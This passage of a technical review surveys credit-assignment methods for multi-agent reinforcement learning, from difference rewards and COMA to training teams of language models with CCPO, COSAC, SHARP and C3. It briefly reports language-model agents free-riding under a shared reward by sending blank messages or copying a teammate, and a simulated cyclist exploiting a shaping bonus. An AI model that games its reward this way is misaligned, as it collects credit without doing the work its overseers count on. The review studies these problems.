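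*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) therefore applies the subtraction to the immediate reward. At each step, its method, Dr.Reinforce, takes the reward and subtracts the average reward over the agent's possible actions, holding the other agents' actions fixed. It then adds up these differences from the current step to the end of the trial and uses the total to update the policy.

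Dr.Reinforce needs the reward function. If the function is unknown, a version called Dr.ReinforceR trains a network to predict the immediate reward from the state and all the agents' actions. This network has as many possible inputs as COMA's critic, but the reward it learns to predict for a given state and set of actions doesn't change when the policies do.

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2022) tested both versions more fully in a journal article with the same title. Teams of three, five or eight agents moved on a 10-by-10 grid. In one task they had to spread out over landmarks without colliding, and in the other they had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight.

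Both versions beat every other learning method in the landmark task, though the gap narrowed as teams grew. They also did best in the prey task, but ordinary policy gradients with the team reward came close. COMA did very poorly there, worse than a method that used a central critic without the counterfactual baseline. The baseline requires accurate estimates for actions that the agents rarely take, so it can amplify a critic's errors.

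The researchers checked this explanation by comparing the networks' predictions with the true values. The reward network's errors were low in both tasks, but in the landmark task the errors of COMA's critic could exceed the entire range of true values.

The size of the advantage is less certain. In the 2021 paper, both COMA and Dr.ReinforceR learned good behaviour with three agents in the landmark task but struggled with eight. In the 2022 article, Dr.ReinforceR was clearly ahead of COMA with three agents and generally matched the version given the true rewards. The article doesn't explain the change.

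On StarCraft II, Castellini and colleagues could use only Dr.ReinforceR, because the game doesn't provide the rewards for actions that units didn't take. Dr.ReinforceR almost always collected at least as much reward as the other methods, and it clearly beat COMA on several maps with mixed teams. But on some difficult maps, it collected far more reward than the others without winning many battles, and COMA did better on a map with swarms of exploding enemies. The researchers suspect that units trained with Dr.ReinforceR chose the action with the most reward at each step, such as hitting an enemy, and never discovered how to win.

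The formula itself favours this behaviour. Suppose a unit can advance or wait, and neither brings an immediate reward. If it advances, the team receives 10 at the next step whatever the unit does then, and if it waits, the team receives nothing. Every action available to the unit at that next step leads to the same reward, so after advancing, the average is also 10 and the difference is 0. The unit's total is 0 whether it advances or waits. An accurate COMA critic, by contrast, would give advancing a Q of 10 and waiting a Q of 0.

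The differences at later steps average out to zero, so only the immediate difference affects the average update. This is because each difference compares the agent's action with the average of its own choices in the situation it has already reached. This does little harm if each step towards a landmark raises the reward at once, but it matters when a unit has to prepare for a later attack.

Castellini and colleagues present a proof that the method converges to a local optimum when agents see the full state. They treat the subtracted terms as independent of the agent's current action, but that action can change the later states in which the method computes those terms, as in the example. They acknowledge that they have no guarantee of convergence when agents have a limited view, as in StarCraft.

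### An estimate from each agent's own records

COMA and Dr.ReinforceR need a central program that knows every agent's actions during training. In *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* (2016), Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues tried to manage with less. Each agent knows its own state and action, and the system broadcasts the value of G. From these records, agent i learns Ĝᵢ, an estimate of the G that usually accompanies each of its own states and actions. Its reward is then

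D̂ᵢ = G(z) − Ĝᵢ(default state, default action).

In a bar problem with 1,000 agents and ten nights, this reward led to nearly the same final score as the exact difference reward, and almost ten times the score with the team reward. It learned more slowly than the exact version. In the rover task, the results were:

| | 10 rovers | 100 rovers |
|---|---|---|
| Score compared with the exact difference reward | 88% | 79% |
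| Gain over the team reward | 23% | 49% |
| Cases in which the estimate was aligned with G | 94% | 78% |

The alignment figures come from a million random situations. Colby and colleagues note that alignment and performance fell together, though two team sizes are too few to establish how they are related.

These gains are hard to explain as noise reduction. The estimate subtracted in D̂ᵢ doesn't depend on what the other agents do at that moment, so their effect on G stays in the reward. The subtraction may instead have helped by keeping rewards close to zero, which can change how readily an agent tries other actions. The experiments don't separate these effects.

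The researchers also tested trained policies on five wheeled robots, with ten standing people as the points to observe. The robots fully observed nine people in the first trial and all ten after the people had moved. A central computer sent each robot the positions of the others. The policies had been trained in simulation, so the trials tested the learned behaviour but not learning the estimate on real robots.

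### Adding advice that cannot be exploited

A designer may know something about a task without knowing the exact comparison. Using that knowledge to add a bonus for behaviour that seems useful is risky. In one experiment, a simulated cyclist received extra reward for staying balanced and learned to ride in circles instead of going to its destination.

Potential-based reward shaping avoids this by giving each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adding γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward when the agent moves from s to s′. The factor γ is the discount on future rewards. If γ is 1, the cyclist gains nothing by riding in a circle, because the additions cancel when it returns to the starting state. (This potential is a designer's hint, not the potential of a game in the earlier sense.)

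In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combined this method with difference rewards in two ways:

- CaP ("counterfactual as potential") keeps the team reward and uses the value of G without the agent as Φ.
- DRiP adds a hand-written potential to the ordinary difference reward.

With CaP, the agents have the same Nash equilibria as with the team reward, even in tasks with multiple steps, where the difference reward doesn't always preserve them.

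The experimenters tested both methods on a beach with 100 tourists and five sections, each with a capacity of seven. DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than the difference reward alone when tourists had a single step. But its potential was based on the best plan, which sends seven tourists to each of four sections and the other 72 to the last one. The speedup therefore reflects the benefit of being given a nearly complete answer. Other potentials helped less, and one made the final score worse.

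CaP, which doesn't need a hand-written potential, beat the plain team reward. It did worse than the team reward with a hand-written potential when it used a single step, but better when it used five.

In a second task, four agents looked for four points near the corners of a grid. Local rewards did as well as difference rewards on a small grid and better on a large one with unreliable movements, because the agents rarely got in each other's way. Here the potential only encouraged agents to leave the centre, yet DRiP scored 196% higher than the difference reward alone on the large grid.

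### Values that add up to the team's

Value decomposition is another way to divide credit, and it doesn't require estimating what would have happened without an agent. Each agent has a network that gives a value to each of its actions, and training adjusts the networks so that their combined value predicts the team's future reward. In value-decomposition networks (VDN), the combined value is the sum. QMIX uses a more flexible combination, with the restriction that raising one agent's value never lowers the combined value. After training, each agent picks its highest-valued action.

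This restriction lets the agents choose separately but limits what the networks can represent. In the earlier two-agent game, G was 0 if both played A, 2 if only agent 2 played B, 3 if only agent 1 played B, and −1 if both did. Agent 1 should therefore play the opposite of agent 2. Neither method can represent this if the agents can't see each other's choices, because agent 1's ranking of its actions has to be the same whatever agent 2 plays. If all four outcomes are equally common in training, the best-fitting sum predicts 1.5 when agent 2 plays A and 0.5 when it plays B, whatever agent 1 does. Agent 2 then chooses A, but agent 1 is indifferent, so the team may get either 3 or 0.

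COMA's critic can represent all four outcomes because it takes the other agent's action as an input. But COMA's advantage compares only one agent's actions at a time, so a team at the outcome worth 2 would still stay there.

Both approaches have trouble when the team receives a reward only at the end. In *TAR²*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) argue that COMA needs more frequent feedback and that the assumptions behind VDN and QMIX may fail when rewards are rare. They train a network to split the final reward across time steps and agents. For example, if the final reward is 100, a time step with a weight of 0.2 receives 20, and an agent with half the credit for that step receives 10. Unlike difference rewards, these shares always add up to the team's reward. Kapoor and colleagues report faster learning and higher final rewards than two other methods of this kind in a simplified version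 of the StarCraft benchmark and in simulated football.

### Counterfactual credit today, and teams that change

Recent papers still treat COMA as a standard example of counterfactual credit, but often build new methods on MAPPO. *MARS-RA* (2026) compares its method with COMA, QMIX and an approximation of the Shapley value. The method assigns credit by prompting a multimodal language model to compare agents' contributions, then uses the answers in MAPPO training. *Coordination Matters* (2026) examines how larger teams affect VDN, QMIX, MAPPO and independent learners, and does not include COMA. Researchers still compare an agent's action with alternatives, but they no longer usually start from COMA's way of learning that comparison.

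Most of these methods assume that the team stays the same. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (Saleh Abadi and Soh, 2025) examines what happens when the team changes. It distinguishes changes in the agents present, in the tasks, and in what each agent can do. For example, a firefighter that leaves to recharge may miss the reward for a fire it helped put out.

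They trained MAPPO and DQN, a method that learns action values, on a small simulated wildfire with three firefighters and two initial fires. In the changing versions, firefighters left to recharge or repair equipment, new fires appeared, and equipment wore out. Average reward fell with each kind of change, and most when all three occurred together. Training also became less stable and took about 1.2 times as long.

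Saleh Abadi and Soh attribute these losses to wrongly assigned credit. But a team with absent firefighters, more fires or damaged equipment would score lower even with perfect credit, and the experiment doesn't measure the best possible score under each condition. The less stable training is better evidence of a learning problem, though difficulties other than credit assignment could also cause it. The study didn't test COMA or an exact difference reward.

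If a designer can compute G for any group, a difference reward needs no special treatment when an agent leaves, but a learned critic trained on full teams has to estimate values for groups that rarely or never appeared in its training. With a simulator that can be rerun, as in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), researchers can check such estimates against what happens when one agent acts differently.

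## Teams of language models: who contributed to the answer

A team of language models that communicate in text is easier to replay than a StarCraft battle. A program can delete or replace one message, have the models rewrite the messages that follow, and check the new answer. In StarCraft, nobody could replay a battle with one unit acting differently, so the critic had to estimate the result.

Each agent in a team of language models usually has a role. For example, a planner breaks a problem into steps, a solver works through them and a checker looks for mistakes. The agents can be separate models or one model with different instructions. An agent's action is a whole message, and G is the score of the final answer, often 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The usual training method gives every agent G as its reward.

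Suppose a planner and a solver both get a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and the solver can answer eight out of ten maths problems alone. The planner can free-ride by sending blank messages and still get a reward of 1 for each of those eight. If the planner instead suggests the wrong formula on the ninth problem and the solver applies it without a mistake, both get 0, although only the planner's message needs to change.

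Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found free-riding in a team where a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns. During training with a shared reward, the reasoning agent began to send blank messages or copy the planning agent. The team's score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute the free-riding partly to the training formula, which divides each update by the number of turns. If two conversations earn the same reward, the shorter one affects the model more, and conversations with blank messages tend to be short.

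Removing the division helped but didn't solve the problem. The score rose to 78.4 with two added rewards, one for messages that influence the next message and another for restarting after a bad start. But influence isn't the same as contribution, because a misleading message can also have a strong influence.

*Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of misplaced blame. One agent searched a long conversation for evidence, and a second used that evidence to answer a question about the conversation. In three out of four attempts, the second agent answered "not mentioned". That was the right response to the evidence it had, because the first agent's search had missed the relevant passage.

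### Letting the Solver answer alone

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply the difference reward to a team of two. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, works as follows for each problem:

1. The Thinker writes four messages, and the Solver answers once after reading each of them.
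2. The Solver also answers the problem four times without any message.
3. A program checks all eight answers.
4. The Thinker's credit for each message is the score of the team's answer minus the score of one of the solo answers.
5. The program rescales the credits and uses them to make each message more or less likely in future.

Step 5 subtracts a running average from the credit, divides by a running standard deviation and limits the result to between −1 and 1. It then compares the four messages by subtracting the average of their results from each one and dividing by their standard deviation. This comparison comes from GRPO, a common training algorithm for language models, and also happens when the agents share one reward.

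Suppose the running average is 0 and the four attempts turn out like this:

| Attempt | Team's answer | Solo answer | Thinker's credit | Final signal with CCPO | Final signal with a shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | −1 | −1.4 | −1 |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The solo answers don't depend on the Thinker's message, so the usual alignment proof applies to the average credit. Li and colleagues also prove that subtracting the solo score leaves the average update unchanged, under the same condition as for COMA's baseline. They argue that a redundant Thinker now gets zero credit instead of an undeserved reward.

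But the credits in the table depend partly on chance, because the solo answers are separate random samples that are paired arbitrarily with the messages. If the solo answers of attempts 1 and 2 had come in the opposite order, the two messages would have swapped credits. Subtracting the average of the four solo scores would remove this chance, but the credits would then be 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the last rescaling would turn them into exactly the shared-reward signal. GRPO already compares attempts at the same problem, so the solo answers can add little except noise to the Thinker's signal.

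The Solver has no difference reward of its own, because without the Solver there is no final answer. Its signal is a weighted average of the team score and the solo score, each rescaled. The weight on the team score grows with the Thinker's past contributions. If these average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight is 55%.

With four attempts per problem, CCPO needs 12 messages instead of eight and eight checks instead of four. Li and colleagues trained on 7,500 maths problems and compared CCPO with a shared reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the shared reward first and CCPO second.

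| Model | MATH500 | AIME25 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | – | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | – | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 13.3 → 10.0 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 → 79.4 | 13.3 → 6.7 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

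CCPO scored higher in 13 of the 18 comparisons, including all four on MATH500, which resembles the training problems. But each score comes from a single training run, and sampling error alone is about 2 percentage points on 500 problems. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the large differences in score there amount to four to six answers.

The results were closer with GSPO, a variant of GRPO. CCPO led in seven comparisons, trailed in five and tied in three. One of the losses was on MATH500, where a team of Olmo 3 7B models scored 84.4 with CCPO and 87.0 with the shared reward. Li and colleagues don't claim that CCPO is always better, and they point out that the methods used different amounts of computation.

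They also tested whether the trained Solvers used the Thinker's messages by removing the Thinker. The MATH500 scores of three teams fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the messages helped, but the Solvers kept most of their accuracy without them.

### Credit in a chain of agents

In a longer chain, the designer can't simply ask the last agent to answer alone, because that would remove everyone before it. *COSAC* handles chains by measuring how much each agent's message changed the score the team could expect:

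credit of agent k = E[R | messages up to and including k's] − E[R | messages before k's],

where R is the team's score. The second term averages over the messages that agent k could have written and the ways later agents would have responded to them. It is the aristocrat utility adapted to agents that take turns.

COSAC estimates both terms without scoring any additional answers. It sorts each agent's messages into a few types and uses regression to give each type a value, so that the values of a team's messages add up to roughly the team's score. The later agents then write new continuations, which COSAC scores with the fitted values.

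For example, suppose a planner chooses equally often between plan A, with a fitted value of 0.3, and plan B, with a fitted value of 0.1. The solver's work is worth 0.5 if careful and 0.2 if hasty. It is careful 80% of the time after plan A and 40% of the time after plan B. Plan A's own value is 0.1 above the planner's average. The solver's expected value is 0.44 after plan A and 0.38 on average, which adds 0.06. The planner's credit for plan A, including its effect on the solver, is therefore 0.16.

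The first test used simple simulated agents that each picked one of four actions. The table shows how far their scores fell short of the optimum during learning, on a normalised scale. MA-GRPO is GRPO in which every agent receives the team reward.

| Method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents | 8 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-GRPO | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.103 | 0.102 |

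The team reward worked better than separate credit with two agents and about as well with four. As in the bar problem, separate credit became more useful as the team grew.

COSAC also did worse than the team reward when the value of one agent's action depended entirely on another's. In one game, two agents earned 1 if their numbers were both odd or both even, and lost 1 otherwise. No sum of separate values can represent this rule. COSAC's shortfall was 0.144, compared with 0.104 for the team reward. COSAC's shortfall fell to 0.084 when the regression gave a value to each pair of actions, but the number of combinations grows quickly with team size.

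In the next test, four small language models answered a multiple-choice science question in turn, each reading the earlier answers. The experimenters rewarded agreement on the correct answer, individual correctness, or an equal mix of the two. The table shows average scores over ten questions.

| What the reward measured | Average during training, MA-GRPO | Average during training, COSAC | Final score, MA-GRPO | Final score, COSAC |
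|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the correct answer | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| Equal mix | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Individual correctness | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

COSAC learned faster in all three versions, but MA-GRPO had a slightly higher final score for individual correctness, within the margin of error.

In the last language-model experiment, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser wrote short Python programs, and their score G was the share of automatic tests that the final program passed. The average score during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with MA-GRPO, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the gain. COSAC was ahead on four tasks, behind on four and level on two, and the overall difference was just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.051). Both methods reached the same final score in 22 of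 30 pairs of runs, so the results suggest that COSAC learns faster on some tasks but not that it produces better final programs.

### The Shapley value

COSAC and CCPO both compare what an agent did with some alternative, while its teammates are present. The Shapley value also considers how much the agent would contribute to smaller teams. Imagine that the agents join one at a time, and that each receives the increase in the score when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average of this increase over all possible orders of joining. Write v(S) for the score of a group S and n for the number of agents. Then

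φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't contain agent i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. In every order, the increases add up to the full team's score (if an empty team scores zero), so the Shapley values do too. Agents with identical contributions get equal values, and an agent that never changes the score gets zero.

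In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose training language models with these values, but don't test the idea. Their example is a team with a Planner, a Database agent that looks up figures and an Analyst that writes the answer. To score a smaller group, they would replay the conversation up to the first missing agent's turn. From then on, the remaining agents would write new messages, and the missing ones would send a default message or nothing.

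This team shows how Shapley values and difference rewards can favour different choices. Suppose the Analyst can either rely on the Database agent's figures or answer from memory. Without the Analyst, there is no answer and the score is 0. The other scores, out of 10, are:

| Who is present | Analyst uses the figures | Analyst answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 0 | 6 |
| Analyst and Planner | 0 | 6 |
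| Analyst and Database agent | 6 | 6 |
| All three | 9 | 6 |

If the Analyst uses the figures, its contribution in the six possible orders is 0, 0, 0, 6, 9 and 9, so its Shapley value is 4. If it answers from memory, it contributes 6 in every order. The credits are therefore:

| | Figures: Shapley value | Figures: difference reward | Memory: Shapley value | Memory: difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
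| Planner | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Database agent | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Analyst | 4 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum | 9 | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| G | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

The Shapley values always add up to G, but they reward the Analyst more for answering from memory, which lowers G from 9 to 6. This is because the Shapley value counts how much answering from memory would help a team without a Database agent, even though this team has one. The difference rewards add up to 21 when G is 9, but they give the Analyst the right incentive. A designer who wants to divide a fixed payment needs rewards that add up to the total, while one who wants to train the agents needs each agent's reward to rise when its choice raises G.

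### SHARP: a Shapley method that removes one agent

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, short for Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy. A planner divides a question into subtasks and passes them to workers, which search the web or run code. One language model plays all the roles.

SHARP credits each worker with a difference reward, which is the score of the answer minus the score when the program masks that worker's contribution. Despite its name, SHARP doesn't average over smaller teams. A worker's total reward is 0.9 times the team reward, plus 0.9 times its difference reward, plus 0.1 times a score for using its tools correctly.

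The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. This credit isn't aligned with G. The planner gets more credit for a correct answer that depended on a worker than for one it would have got right anyway, although the team score is the same. It also gets the same credit whether a worker does harm or merely fails to help.

The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. MATPO is a similar method in which the planner and workers share one reward.

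| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent trained with GRPO | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
| MATPO | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

The paper reports average improvements of 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent ones, but these averages include comparisons with untrained systems. The improvement over MATPO is about 6%. The largest gain was 3.76 points on MuSiQue, the only one of the four benchmarks used for training. That is a difference of seven or eight questions on a 200-question test.

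Credit for the planner and credit for the workers both seem to matter. On MuSiQue, the score was 47.60 with credit only for the planner, 48.00 with credit only for the workers and 50.76 with both. Computing the credits roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained team then used about 8,300 tokens (short pieces of text) per question instead of 9,100.

### When a missing message changes the conversation

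Masking a worker changes what the other agents read. A solver that receives an empty message may guess, complain or start again, and none of this shows how it would have responded to a different useful message. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Trace Is the State* that deleting an agent can bias its credit, and that running more trials doesn't remove this bias. The bias is the same for every message the agent could have written at that point, so it doesn't change which message gets the most credit. But it differs between points in the conversation, so comparing the credits of different agents is unreliable.

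C3 replaces a message with others that the same agent could have written in the same situation. For each alternative, the later agents finish the task again. A message's credit is its average score minus the average score of the alternatives. This credit includes the effect of the later agents' reactions, unlike in the rover experiments that kept all other paths fixed.

C3's ranking of messages, based on four reruns per message, had a correlation of 0.69 with a more precise ranking based on 16. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29. Two 16-rerun rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room for improvement. A two-agent team trained with C3 scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than one trained with the stronger of two other methods, averaged over five runs.

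These reruns are valid only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. If an agent has changed a live website, restoring the text of the conversation doesn't restore the website. The reruns also take more compute as the conversation gets longer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, identifies this as C3's main limitation. A limit of eight reruns per problem isn't enough to try two alternatives for each of five messages.

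*COSAC* similarly objects that every rerun in C3 needs another score. In its test with simulated agents, each method was allowed to score the same number of answers, and C3 had the largest shortfall at every team size. C3 is therefore better suited to tasks where answers are easy to check, such as maths problems with known solutions.

### Two agents with the same right answer

If two workers find the same fact, removing either one leaves the answer correct, so both get zero credit, as surplus rovers at a point do. *Who Deserves the Reward?* reports that after training with SHARP, 12.96% of workers had positive credit and 4.40% had negative credit. The other 83% made no difference to the score, which the paper takes as a sign that much of the work in such teams is redundant.

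Li and colleagues see zero credit for a redundant agent as an advantage because it discourages free-riding. However, a backup can be useful even if it makes no difference in most runs. Suppose each of two workers independently finds a needed fact 80% of the time. When both succeed, each gets a difference reward of 0. In 16% of runs, a given worker succeeds while the other fails, and it gets 1. Its average credit is therefore 0.16, which is also the amount it adds to the team's success rate by raising it from 80% to 96%. The training signal is correct on average, even though it is usually zero, so a zero in one run is misleading only if someone uses it to decide whether to keep a worker.

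The Shapley value gives each worker half the credit when both succeed. An agent that duplicates another's work can therefore still get half the credit in this example, although Yang and colleagues write that such an agent gains almost nothing under the Shapley value. SHARP adds the team reward, which avoids leaving both workers without a reward but also rewards workers that did nothing useful.

### When the score is wrong

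All these methods depend on the score, and aligning rewards with G doesn't help if G is wrong, as with the commuters. One of SHARP's published examples asks which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported that no formal parties existed at the time, and the team answered accordingly. When the worker was masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper lists the worker as harmful, so the team's answer must have been scored as wrong and the planner's as right. But the Democratic-Republican Party dates from the 1790s, so the worker lost credit for a correct report.

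Random errors are a problem too, because a difference reward contains the errors of two scores. Suppose a judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong, independently each time. If a team's answer is right both with and without a certain agent, that agent's credit should be zero, but it will be 1 or −1 in 18% of cases.

Unit tests and known answers reduce this risk, but many tasks have neither, so a language model has to judge the work. Li and colleagues tried a limited form of this in a second method, SEPO, where the Thinker and Solver rate themselves and each other. A program still checks the final answer and gives a base reward of 1 or −1. The ratings can change each agent's reward by at most 0.2, so a wrong answer still gets a negative reward. SEPO's results were mixed, and they offer no theoretical guarantee for it.

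Ma and colleagues use a language model to compare four attempts at the same question and decide which agent's written instructions need to change. The model must cite the steps that support its decision, and a program checks that those steps exist. The method then tests the new instructions on separate questions and keeps them only if the score doesn't drop by more than a set tolerance. In a test with deliberately harmful instructions, the method identified all of them, while an earlier method that judged each attempt separately got two wrong. The checks can catch a bad decision by the model, but they rely on the final answers being scored correctly.
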